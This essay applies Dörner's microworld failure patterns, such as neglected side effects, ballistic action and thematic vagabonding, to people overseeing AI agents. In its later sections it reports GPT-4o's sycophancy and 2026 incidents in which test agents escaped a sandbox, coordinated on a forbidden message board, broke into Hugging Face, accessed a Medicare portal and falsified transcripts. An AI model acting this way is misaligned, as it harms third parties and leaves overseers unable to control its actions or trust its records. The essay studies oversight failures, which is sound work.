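# Dörner's failure patterns in the Lohhausen and Tanaland simulations, and which of them would recur in overseeing AI operations

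## The simulated town and region, and what participants were asked to do

In the mid-1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began to study how people think about problems too large and complex for anyone to grasp in full. He and his colleagues programmed computer models of a region and later of a town, put people in charge of them, and recorded what those people asked, said and decided over simulated years. Psychologists call such a simulation a microworld, meaning one in which a participant governs a town, region or firm for simulated months or years. Dörner's work began with Tanaland, an invented region of a developing country in Africa, and Lohhausen, an invented small town in central Europe. Almost everyone failed in Tanaland and many failed in Lohhausen. Their failures followed similar patterns, which Dörner's group named.

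People now oversee AI operations, which did not exist when Dörner ran these studies. An AI operation is ongoing work that AI systems largely carry out themselves, such as the work of a fleet of coding agents or an automated service. The operator runs the operation and can intervene while it is under way, while the auditor examines it from outside or afterwards and reports on it. Nobody in Dörner's laboratory supervised an AI system, so we can only infer from his observations whether his participants would have made the same mistakes in either job. The report describes those observations first.

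### Why the researchers built a game

In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity"), a lecture he gave in Berlin, Dörner (1983) started from the premise that people can store enormous amounts of connected knowledge over the long term but can take in and properly process only a little new information at a time. A fast-changing environment full of connections requires them to process a lot of it at once. He wanted to know in detail how people think when faced with that demand.

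It is hard to observe how politicians and managers make decisions. They do not much like having a psychologist present, and their biographies contain gaps or falsehoods. From readers' letters to newspapers, Dörner learned mainly that ordinary citizens consider politicians idiots or villains, usually both, and believe they would do far better themselves. He therefore let ordinary people try running a simulated town and region.

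According to Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, the early work also arose from disappointment over how poorly IQ tests predicted the way people solve everyday problems. A test item is short, has one right answer and stays the same while the person thinks, none of which is true of running a town.

Dörner and Güss (2022) explain in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* why they did not rely on accident reports. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster already know the outcome, which makes the fatal step look obvious. Different investigators also identify different causes for the same disaster. And sound decisions sometimes end badly, which a collection of disasters cannot reveal. In a microworld, the researcher can watch the decision before anyone knows its outcome, although the place is invented.

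### Tanaland

Dörner and Reither (1978) published the Tanaland study in *Über das Problemlösen in sehr komplexen Realitätsbereichen* ("On Problem Solving in Very Complex Domains of Reality"). In *Solving Complex Problems*, a survey of the field, the psychologist Joachim Funke counts it among the earliest simulations of its kind. The program models an African landscape with its plants, its animals and two peoples who live by cattle and sheep farming. Feedback links its 54 variables, amplifying growth in some parts of the model and limiting it in others.

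The participant played a technical adviser on agriculture and had to improve the living conditions of the population. Although called an adviser, the participant had dictatorial powers, according to a reader's online summary of Dörner's later book *The Logic of Failure*. Participants could fertilise fields, irrigate, build dams and roads, or improve medical care. They had six occasions in ten simulated years to review what they had done and change it. Both figures come from readers' summaries of the book, and Funke's survey does not repeat them. If the occasions were evenly spaced, the region ran for about twenty months at a time without intervention.

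Funke reports that almost no participant succeeded. A typical run began well and ended in famine. Dörner and Reither attributed the failures to "linear thinking", meaning that participants followed a single line from cause to effect when the causes formed a network.

### Lohhausen

Lohhausen was the same idea on a much larger scale. Dörner, Heinz Kreuzig, Franz Reither and Thea Stäudel published the study as a monograph in 1983 after five years of work. According to Funke, 48 participants each governed the town for ten simulated years in eight two-hour sittings. He reports that the program had more than 2,000 variables and that each participant produced roughly 100,000 data points, or nearly five million in total.

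Each participant acted as mayor of Lohhausen, with instructions to look after the town's prosperity in the short and long term. The role carried more power than most real mayors have. The blog post *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), another reader's account of the book, describes a town with a bank, shops, medical practices and restaurants, where the mayor controlled spending and the important strategic decisions. The main enterprise was a watch factory, which the town owned, according to the post. If that is right, the mayor was also responsible for the factory, and a bad year there would have reduced the town's income.

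Participants had sixteen hours to cover 120 simulated months, an average of eight minutes per month, which is a different rhythm from Tanaland's. A mayor who made a decision in the second sitting had six more sittings to find out its effects and was free to ask about them.

The English edition of Dörner's book calls Lohhausen "Greenvale". The printed text of his 1983 lecture has "Tamaland" for Tanaland, evidently a misprint.

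### What happened in a session

A session began with a written or spoken briefing on the situation. The briefing mixed large problems with small ones and did not mark which were which. As Dörner describes it, a new mayor of Lohhausen learned that many young people had no work, that the swimming pool needed new tiles, and that the roads to the surrounding country were poor, among other problems. The mayor then had to act without being given a list of options.

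The participant put questions to the experimenter and got answers from the model. In Dörner's example, a mayor asks how many apprentices are without a training place, and the answer is 353. The participant could ask for more detail and think aloud for as long as the session allowed, then make decisions, such as building housing and finding the money for it. The decisions were entered into the computer, which calculated the consequences, and the participant then faced the changed town.

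Participants had to ask the experimenter for every number, so their requests revealed more than a record of clicks would, including which numbers they thought worth having and in what order. The team recorded the sessions on audio or video and later coded the tapes to measure how often particular elements occurred, how likely one kind of step was to follow another, and whether anything recurred at regular intervals. When Dörner says that a participant jumped between topics, he is drawing on these coded recordings.

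Dörner thought participants took the game seriously. He reports that they quickly sank into their roles and reacted to events with anger, grief, rage and joy. This is his own impression, and it is why he trusted the game to bring out behaviour that a puzzle would not.

### Konrad and Marcus

People could succeed in Lohhausen, unlike in Tanaland. In the section headings of *Die Logik des Misslingens*, the German original of his book, Dörner calls Tanaland's fate lamentable and Lohhausen's "not quite so lamentable."

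In the lecture, Dörner showed the range of results with two participants, code-named Konrad, who governed well, and Marcus, who governed badly. For each, he plotted five quantities over the 120 months: the town's capital, citizens' satisfaction, production, the number of people looking for housing, and unemployment. Both men had the same town, briefing and powers, so the differences between their curves had to come from what they did.

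Two people are too few to prove much, but the wider results show a similar pattern. The team combined its measures of success into one score and compared the twelve best participants with the twelve worst, a procedure that exaggerates contrasts. Industrial earnings, the town's funds, the bank's holdings, the number of inhabitants and the employment rate all developed worse under the weaker group. Funke adds that the experimenters, who knew the system, got higher values than the "good" participants on some of the variables, so even the good participants could have run the town better.

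### MORO, the herders in the Sahel

Several later examples come from a third microworld, MORO, which Dörner, Stäudel and Stefan Strohschneider introduced in 1986. As Dörner and Güss describe it, about 500 semi-nomads live at the southern edge of the Sahel on millet and cattle. The participant is a development worker who has a loan and 20 simulated years to improve their lives. A session usually lasts an hour and a half to two hours. In the classic version, the participant sits at a desk without a computer and asks a facilitator for information, such as the number of cattle, the groundwater level or the cash in the bank. The participant can ask about 45 of the 65 variables the program simulates. The program can carry out 25 kinds of action, from drilling wells to selling cattle, but the participant never sees the list and has to think of them. If someone proposes an action outside the program,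 such as developing tourism, the facilitator finds a plausible reason to refuse. The main dangers are overgrazing and falling groundwater, which both build up slowly. Dörner and Güss also used simulations of a chocolate firm in Vienna (CHOCO FINE, with more than 1,000 variables) and of forest-fire command (WINFIRE, which lasts about 15 minutes).

### Six features that make such tasks hard

Despite their surface differences, the nomad tribe, the chocolate factory and the town hall share a structure. In *Störungen und Fehler beim Denken und Problemlösen* ("Disturbances and Errors in Thinking and Problem Solving"), Schaub divides it into six features and describes the errors each one makes likely.

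More variables matter at once than anyone can attend to in the time available, so the participant has to set priorities. They can go wrong by setting none or by sticking to one for too long.

The variables are also connected. Schaub compares such a system to a sprung mattress, which wobbles in many places when pressed in one. In MORO, wells provide water for cattle, and the cattle eat the grass until it runs out. An action almost always has more than one effect, and the typical error is to consider only the intended one.

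The situation changes even when participants do nothing. Cattle, for example, keep breeding while participants read. Participants are therefore under time pressure and have to forecast, which people do badly because they tend to extend growth in a straight line. In an invented example, a herd of 1,000 grows by 10 per cent a year. Someone who sees 100 new animals in the first year and adds 100 for every year after it expects 3,000 after twenty years, but the pasture will have to feed about 6,700.

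Parts of the system stay hidden, so the participant has to model them from indicators and may choose the wrong indicator or build too simple a model.

There are several goals, and some of them conflict. Schaub's example is a firm that wants both large profits and high wages. The goals are often vague too. "My firm should do better" gives no guidance until someone decides what "better" means, and until then the conflict stays hidden.

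Finally, the situation is at least partly new to the person in it, who has to explore and form hypotheses. The error is to miss this and treat the situation as familiar.

Funke, who traces the first five features on the list to Dörner's early work, objects that the number of variables and their connectedness are hard to tell apart. He also points out that hidden parts and multiple goals depend on how much the experimenter tells participants and which goals the instructions set, rather than on the simulated system itself. This seems right, and it means an experimenter could make Lohhausen easier by telling the mayor more, without changing the program.

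### Where the participant sat

A participant acting as mayor of Lohhausen could ask questions, give orders, see the results and give new orders, and an operator overseeing AI agents is in the same position. Funke made a similar connection well before there were AI agents to supervise. He wrote that as automation advances, the operator of a complex technical system becomes a solver of complex problems and is no longer merely a controller. This was an observation about where the field was heading, and he did not test it on Lohhausen's mayors.

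Dörner's work is less direct evidence about auditors than about operators, because no participant in either study had to examine someone else's government and report on it. The researchers came closest to auditing when they went through the tapes afterwards, but nobody recorded their mistakes.

### The patterns

The following sections examine these errors. The short definitions of ballistic action, thematic vagabonding, repair-service behaviour, encapsulation and methodism follow Schaub.

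- Neglect of side effects: overlooking the consequences of a decision other than the intended one, including long-range effects, which appear much later.
- Ballistic action: taking a decision and never checking what it did, as with a cannonball that nobody can steer after firing.
- Thematic vagabonding: moving quickly from problem to problem without finishing any.
- Repair-service behaviour: treating whichever fault is most conspicuous, for want of a clear goal.
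- Encapsulation: retreating into a small, manageable part of the task while the main problems go untreated.
- Overcorrection: making a correction too large for the deviation, usually before the previous one has taken effect.
- Reductive hypothesis: an explanation that traces everything in a system to one cause.
- Methodism: reusing a method that once worked without checking that its conditions still hold.

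## Side effects that were not foreseen and not checked

People neglect side effects while planning a measure, and they act ballistically when they fail to check on it afterwards. These two failures are easy to confuse because either can lead to the same ruined pasture.

Failing to foresee side effects and failing to check for them can each occur without the other. A mayor who gives no thought to side effects but inspects the town every month will notice them soon, often while they are still small. If a careful planner never checks the results, everything depends on the plan having been right.

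Schaub says that decision-makers should check, after acting, whether the measure worked and what else has changed, either because of the measure or because the system changed by itself. He says people look for the reasons when something went well but not when it went badly, and often do not check for side effects at all.

### How Tanaland starved

In Funke's survey, a typical run in Tanaland begins with improvement and ends in famine. The measures available to the participants suggest how the improvement could have led to the famine.

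The adviser improves medical care, and fewer people die. Fertiliser and irrigation raise the harvest, so people also eat better. The adviser intended these effects, and for some years all the figures improve. But the people who survive have children, who later have children of their own, so the population grows by a percentage of itself. The harvest does not grow this way, because each dam waters a limited area and the adviser has to build another for each further increase. Eventually there are more people than the fields can feed.

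This is a reconstruction of the common course, and individual runs will have gone wrong in their own ways. But none of the decisions along the way has to look harmful. Better medicine and a bigger harvest are both good things, so the plan can seem complete to the person making it.

An invented example makes the timing clearer. Suppose a region grows food for 1,000 people and adds enough for another 40 every year, while its population of 700 grows by 6 per cent a year. After t years, it has food for 1,000 + 40t people and a population of 700 × 1.06^t.

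| Year | People the food can feed | Population | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 937 | 263 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 1,254 | 146 |
| 13 | 1,520 | 1,493 | 27 |
| 14 | 1,560 | 1,583 | −23 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 2,245 | −445 |

The population exceeds the food supply between years 13 and 14. By year 12, the region has had a record harvest every year and nobody has gone hungry. But the population was growing faster than the food supply from the start, since the first year added 42 people and food for only 40.

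An adviser who notices those 42 people but assumes the trend is linear will still not worry, because a surplus of 300 that shrinks by two a year should last 150 years. An adviser could therefore fail to foresee the famine either by overlooking the link between health and population or by badly misjudging how fast it works.

A late effort does not delay the shortage by much either. If the adviser doubles the yearly increase in food from year 12 onwards, the first shortage comes in year 17 instead of year 14. Tanaland's own figures must have been harsher than these, because its famines came within ten simulated years.

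### The wells and the herd of 1,000

Dörner and Güss describe a similar chain in MORO, the simulation of herders in the Sahel. One team did not discuss goals or strategy. They acted at once on the complaints in the briefing, too little water and more tsetse flies, by drilling deep wells and hiring a company to spray insecticide.

The herd grew at first, but more cattle ate more grass, until they had eaten all of it and destroyed the vegetation beyond recovery. Dörner and Güss end their account there. Hunger probably followed, since the Moros had experienced famines before, but this is an inference.

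Thirst and the disease that the flies carry had kept the herd small. The team relaxed both limits at once, which left the supply of grass as the remaining limit, and cattle that reach that limit destroy the grass.

The case also shows how far follow-up can make up for poor planning. A team that kept asking about the pasture might have sold cattle in time, but because the damage was permanent, asking for the first time after the grass had gone would have been too late to reverse it.

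More planning would not necessarily have saved them. Another MORO team calculated that a herd of 1,000 cattle, growing by 25 per cent a year, would produce 250 new animals. The Moros slaughter 150 cows a year, so 100 would be left over. The team sold every animal above the 1,000.

The subtraction is correct, but other parts of the system can change several of the numbers in it. According to Dörner and Güss, a herd of young cattle does not grow at all. Sleeping sickness kills many cows, and the Moros slaughter more cattle as their population grows. If the herd grew by 15 per cent a year instead of 25, it would only just replace the animals slaughtered, even if their number stayed at 150. The herd actually shrank steeply, and the team had to spend a lot of money buying cattle to get back to the roughly 2,800 it needed.

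A third team considered enlarging the pasture and fields but dropped the idea after calculating that the existing area was enough for the existing cattle. The team did not allow for having more cattle later.

In the first two of these MORO cases, as in Tanaland, the participants saw success first. The herd grew after the team drilled the wells, and the cattle sale brought in very good revenue. An early check of these results would have confirmed the plan, so telling people to check results is not enough. The participants would have had to check the grass while the cattle were still doing well.

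### A campaign that worked, and nobody noticed

Dörner and Güss illustrate ballistic action with a MORO case in which the action succeeded. A team developed a detailed campaign to change what the Moros ate and spent heavily on it, including on nutrition specialists. In the following simulated year, the team turned to other problems and did not examine what the campaign had done. The campaign had a large effect. The Moros were eating less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle.

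The team missed an opportunity because it did not notice its success. This kind of loss is easy to overlook when so many of the reported cases end in famine. The success could also have become dangerous, because if people eat less beef and nobody sells the spare cattle, the herd grows and can overgraze the land. Dörner and Güss do not report that this happened.

Schaub calls such decisions "fire and forget". The person who makes the decision then stops thinking about it, although they could usually still steer its course. Schaub adds that in organisations, many decisions never get through the hierarchy to the people who should carry them out, or reach them in a changed form. The decision-maker hears of this late, if at all, and by then has forgotten the matter.

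Dörner and Güss give one example of each error they describe and did not count how often any of them occurred. Their case shows that a team of adults can pay for a large campaign and fail to look at the result, but not that most teams would. Tanaland is poor evidence too. If its participants could review their decisions only six times in ten years, the rules forced them to leave measures unexamined for long stretches. Lohhausen and MORO are better evidence, because a mayor or development worker there could have asked about the results and didn't.

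Schaub also cautions that none of these behaviours is an error in every situation. Under time pressure, for instance, detailed planning can be the wrong choice. The same must be true of checking, since it takes time away from other work.

### Why checking is hard

Not every failure to check is due to laziness. Schaub gives two reasons why a person who wants to check may be unable to. Measures often have a long dead time, a period after the decision when nothing visible happens. Many other influences also act on the same quantity, so the decision-maker can no longer isolate the effect of the measure. Delay alone causes trouble even with a single control and a single reading, as in the cold-store task described in a later section.

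One MORO team did check but drew the wrong conclusion. It had been spraying against tsetse flies and found that their number had risen from about 30,000 to 30,500 in a year. The team decided that the insecticide was useless and stopped spraying, when in fact the spraying had kept the number from climbing much further. The fly population then rose, with catastrophic consequences for the cattle.

The two figures were accurate but not enough, because the team needed to compare the result with the number of flies there would have been without the spraying. Nobody can look that number up, so the team would have had to estimate it beforehand. The figure of 30,500 would then have looked like good news. Checking a result therefore depends on planning, which includes writing down what should happen and by when.

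MORO warns its participants of problems, which real systems may not do. The program produces alarm messages when conditions deteriorate considerably and complaints when the Moros are dissatisfied. The facilitator reads these out, so a participant who has forgotten about the wells will eventually hear of the problem.

### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt off

An AI company changing a widely used model is a little like the team with the wells, because one change can affect many kinds of behaviour at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decisions. "Sycophancy" is the field's word for a model's tendency to please the user. In this case it included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive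 actions, as well as flattery.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

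Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably encouraged sycophancy too. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

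Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on the harm a malicious user could do. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance.

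Expert testers also talked to the model before launch. None of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few experienced testers, and it decided to launch the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The case fits the neglect of side effects well. Several individually sensible measures removed a check on an unwanted quantity, while the indicators that staff were watching improved. The fit is imperfect because the MORO team seems not to have thought about the grass at all, whereas people at OpenAI knew about the side effect in general terms but had no measure of it. OpenAI also gives no figure for how often its testers had been uneasy about an update that then turned out fine, so it is hard to tell whether overruling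 them was a bad rule or a reasonable rule with a bad result.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and staff spent the next two days monitoring early use, so this was not ballistic action. By Sunday they could see the problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. They could do this because the old model, unlike the Moros' grass, still existed. But restoring it could not undo anything users had already done on the sycophantic model's advice, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

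### The Medicare portal

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are better tests of missing follow-up. In both, OpenAI was running agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, in training or testing and not for customers. (Anthropic had trouble with misconfigured evaluations in the same year, which a later section takes up.)

On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for information on public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told reporters that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

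OpenAI learned of this in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Staff found the Australian incident while reviewing earlier training incidents because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company had complained. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed the Australian government at a publicly available address. Services Australia, which runs the portal, reported the matter to the government's cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

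So the operator discovered the access only because its staff were reading its records after a different incident. The Australian government learned of it from the operator. The government's own systems had not detected the access, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to find out why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

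OpenAI's conduct from June to August comes close to what Dörner calls ballistic action. It started an agent, and for about two months nobody there found out what the agent had done to someone else's website. A test is designed to produce a score, and the score measures only the intended effect, which would explain the delay. This explanation is an inference, since OpenAI has not said who looked at what after this run.

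OpenAI already knew about the breach during the delay from August to September, so this delay has little to do with acting without checking the results. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. This resembles the behaviour of Dörner's participants who kept collecting information when they should have acted.

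Checking late is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors, at more than half a million US dollars a day. By then it had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and that this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. If his account is accurate, the warning came sooner because OpenAI was checking the models while they ran.

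### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

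The technical report that OpenAI published in August makes it possible to follow the staff as well as the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some unauthorised internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert pointed to scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
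| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software store | They took the store offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew of |
| 7 July | | They resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | They had learned of the break-in that Hugging Face had announced the day before | They asked Hugging Face, as one of its customers, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
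| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity involving internal credentials | They began an investigation and started stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them | They connected the two incidents and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI thus knew of the break-in by 17 July, when it asked the victim whether it had been harmed, but connected the attack with its own agents only on the 20th, a week after the attack had ended. It made the connection by following up its own alert of 19 July and comparing what it found with what Hugging Face told it. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

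This was only partly ballistic action. On 27 June people looked, understood a good deal of what they saw, and decided that it could continue. They were more like the team that read the fly count correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. According to OpenAI, the responders that day had even recognised the improvised message board, so it is stranger that the leaders handling the outage a week later did not know of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the same admission about the sighting in late May. The warnings seem to have been lost on their way up the hierarchy, whereas Schaub's decision-makers lost track of the orders they sent down one.

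The repair of early July fits the pattern better. A repair, like any other decision, has effects that somebody has to check. Responders closed the routes they had found, and the tests were running again two days after the alert. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and access to the internet. The next detection in OpenAI's timeline is the alert of 19 July, twelve days after the restart.

Most of this rests on OpenAI's own account of its staff. For METR's investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, but their remit did not include OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though hindsight also makes such signals seem clearer than they were at the time.

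METR's investigators also had too much material to read themselves, a problem that no MORO participant had with only 45 quantities to ask about. There were more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the group had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

### Agents are not cattle

Dörner's simulations are a poor comparison for what the agents did on their own initiative. In MORO, fixed equations determine the effects of a well, so a participant could in principle work them out, even if the chain is long and hard to see. The cattle do not respond to a filled-in well by looking for other water, whereas OpenAI's agents did something like that after the repair of 5 July. An engineer who knew every connection in the software would still have had to guess what the agents would try next. That is more like anticipating another player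 than forecasting a herd, and Dörner's cases of neglected side effects are not evidence of how well people do it.

The human decisions behind the break-in did have side effects in Dörner's sense, though. In two cases, OpenAI got a related behaviour along with the one it wanted. It had trained the model that drove most of the attack to be highly persistent. When staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, they found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent and that training had then reinforced it, which OpenAI thinks may have shaped the model's later behaviour. OpenAI also believes that the forbidden communication began as a by-product of training agents to work in teams.

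The choice of tasks is another example. None of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Persistence is useful when a problem can be solved, but an agent that hardly ever gives up has a lot of time to try other things when the problem may have no solution. Someone could have worked that out beforehand, as with the grass. OpenAI established these links afterwards, using monitoring it had improved with lessons from the incident, so they don't prove that its staff could have seen the trend at the time.

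A MORO participant who asks for the number of cattle can rely on the answer, but an auditor of AI agents has to establish whether a transcript is genuine before using it to find out what happened. METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own work, and that roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale.

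## Jumping from problem to problem (thematic vagabonding)

Thematic vagabonding means moving from problem to problem without finishing any. It appears only when someone has several problems at once, as every mayor of Lohhausen did, whereas neglected side effects and missing follow-up can each spoil a single measure. Schaub says it happens when crises break out in many places. He adds that being so busy makes people look competent to themselves and others, which may be one reason they keep doing it.

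Repair-service behaviour looks similar to vagabonding but differs in how people choose their next problem. In Schaub's account, people who vagabond choose a problem because it looks manageable, and drop it for another when it proves harder than expected. People who behave like a repair service choose the problem that "screams" loudest. A mayor might abandon housing because it has turned out to be difficult or because the swimming pool has started to leak, and an observer has to know which reason applies to tell the two patterns apart. Dörner did not separate them so cleanly. In his 1983 lecture, people who work on the repair-service principle also break off as soon as a more conspicuous fault appears.

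Some switching between problems is sensible. A mayor can't ignore jobs until housing is finished, and loses nothing by turning to the watch factory while waiting for the builders. Schaub recommends choosing problems by importance, urgency and chance of success, while keeping an eye on areas that seem unrelated to the current priority. Giving up on a hopeless problem can also be right. Switching is a failure when the mayor leaves a problem without a good reason or doesn't go back when there is something to do.

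### From "better living conditions" to a half-built estate

The goal in Tanaland, better living conditions, was phrased as a comparative, like making a housing estate "more liveable". Dörner takes such comparatives as a sign that people do not know exactly what they want. They have to work that out first, and many of his participants did not.

An invented case shows how this could lead to jumping. A mayor who wants better living conditions hears that 353 school leavers have no training place and asks the watch factory to take on more apprentices. Before he has found out what this will cost or who will train them, citizens complain that they cannot find housing. His goal of "better living conditions" covers both problems equally well and gives him no way to know when he has finished with either. The housing complaint is newer, so he orders houses, and another complaint arrives before he has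 arranged the loan for them. If his goal had been a training place for every school leaver within two years, he would have known what remained to be done and could have weighed it against the housing shortage.

The mayor may cause some of the later complaints himself. Schaub points out that vague goals hide conflicts, so removing one problem often creates another. If the mayor pays for the houses with money the factory needed for new machines, the factory will draw the most complaints in a year or two. Delay makes things worse, because houses take time to build, and a mayor who sees no improvement after a month may conclude that housing is harder than he thought and drop it.

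Modest, improvised government can reasonably be defended. Schaub cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that fully rational planning demands more information and thought than people can supply, which leaves them "muddling through" in small steps. Small steps can still go in the same direction, and Dörner's group tried to measure whether the Lohhausen mayors' steps did.

### How the researchers measured it

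The team calculated each participant's decision spectrum, the distribution of their decisions over the areas of government, for each of the eight sittings. They then correlated each sitting's spectrum with that of the next. Good participants had relatively high correlations, which Dörner describes as driving in a straight line and changing areas only moderately, while poor participants had low correlations, which he read as constant change without clear priorities.

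Dörner does not give the formula in the lecture, but an ordinary correlation coefficient would work as follows. Let xᵢ be the number of decisions in area i in one sitting and yᵢ the number in the next, with averages x̄ and ȳ. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The value is 1 when the two sittings have the same profile and near 0 when the profile of one gives no clue to the other. These numbers are invented:

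| Area | Steady mayor, sitting 1 | Steady mayor, sitting 2 | Jumping mayor, sitting 1 | Jumping mayor, sitting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Jobs | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Watch factory | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Town finances | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Leisure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total decisions | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.92 for the steady mayor and 0.08 for the jumping mayor. The difference in totals does not affect the correlations, because doubling all the jumping mayor's decisions would leave the coefficient unchanged.

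A high correlation shows that a mayor kept focusing on the same things, which is only useful if those are the right things to focus on. A mayor who made eight decisions about leisure in every sitting and none about anything else would score a perfect 1, even if the town was failing. The next section covers this pattern, called encapsulation.

The researchers traced what participants thought about during an hour. Dörner shows two of these traces, from participants he calls prototypical. Horizontal lines mark how long the participant stayed with a topic, and branches below them mark how far into detail the participant went and when he or she returned to the topic. One participant stayed with a topic for long stretches and returned to it after going into detail. The other changed topics quickly or got stuck in details. Two prototypes illustrate the difference well but can't show how common it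 was.

Other differences in the recordings are consistent with this pattern. Good and poor participants asked questions in much the same way at the start, but the successful ones later asked fewer, more detailed questions. They also paused more often to think about their own strategy, which would give someone who was jumping between problems a chance to notice it.

### The better mayors worked on more problems

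Dörner's counts show that the good participants made more decisions than the poor ones and worked on more "fronts" at once. The failures described above are therefore not a reason to do one thing at a time.

The good mayors also made more decisions for each aim. One who wanted to end the housing shortage would add supporting measures to the main one, such as arranging finance for the building work. Poor mayors made largely unrelated decisions. The good mayors also tended to bundle their decisions at the end of a sitting, while the poor ones spread them throughout. Dörner took this as another sign of how well the good mayors coordinated their decisions.

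So the fault was leaving a problem before the measures taken on it could together produce a result, not attending to many problems. A mayor who pursues five aims with four linked measures for each is busier than one who pursues three aims with one measure for each, but is more likely to have both houses and a loan to pay for them.

It is less certain that jumping caused the bad results. Dörner attributes success and failure to how the participants thought, but a badly run town also produces more emergencies, and a mayor facing a new emergency in every sitting will change areas more often. The groups asked similar questions at the start and diverged as their towns did, which is compatible with this explanation. The influence probably ran both ways. Dörner's theory allows for that, since he traces both jumping and retreat to a person's estimate of their chance of success, which failures lower.

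### Developers with several agents

Software developers now often run several AI coding agents at once, each in its own window with its own task. This resembles the mayor's position more than most office work does, because several problems develop at the same time, whether or not anyone is looking, and one person has to decide where to intervene.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at a research organisation who regularly run several agents at once. The developers most often ran three sessions, and usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. One described concentrating on one window and then being unable to remember, or even find, their instructions to the agent in another. The developers often discovered late that an agent had stopped to ask a question. The signals they missed most often were errors and requests for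 clarification, which needed immediate help.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising AI agents. The developers left work unfinished, but mostly because they turned to something else while an agent was busy. *The Work Behind Delegation* treats this as a normal stage of supervision, called "Wait". One participant used the time to plan the next job and instruct another agent, and another watched YouTube. When a result was bad, the paper reports, developers corrected the agent, repaired the code themselves or went back to planning. Giving up is not one of the seven stages, but it was unlikely to appear in this study because each participant brought a single task with a clear goal that would fit into about 40 minutes.

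In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), participants waiting for an agent kept part of their attention on it while doing other things, because they knew it might finish, stall or ask for something at any moment. Four of them also ran several agents at once, and one spoke of "skipping between conversations".

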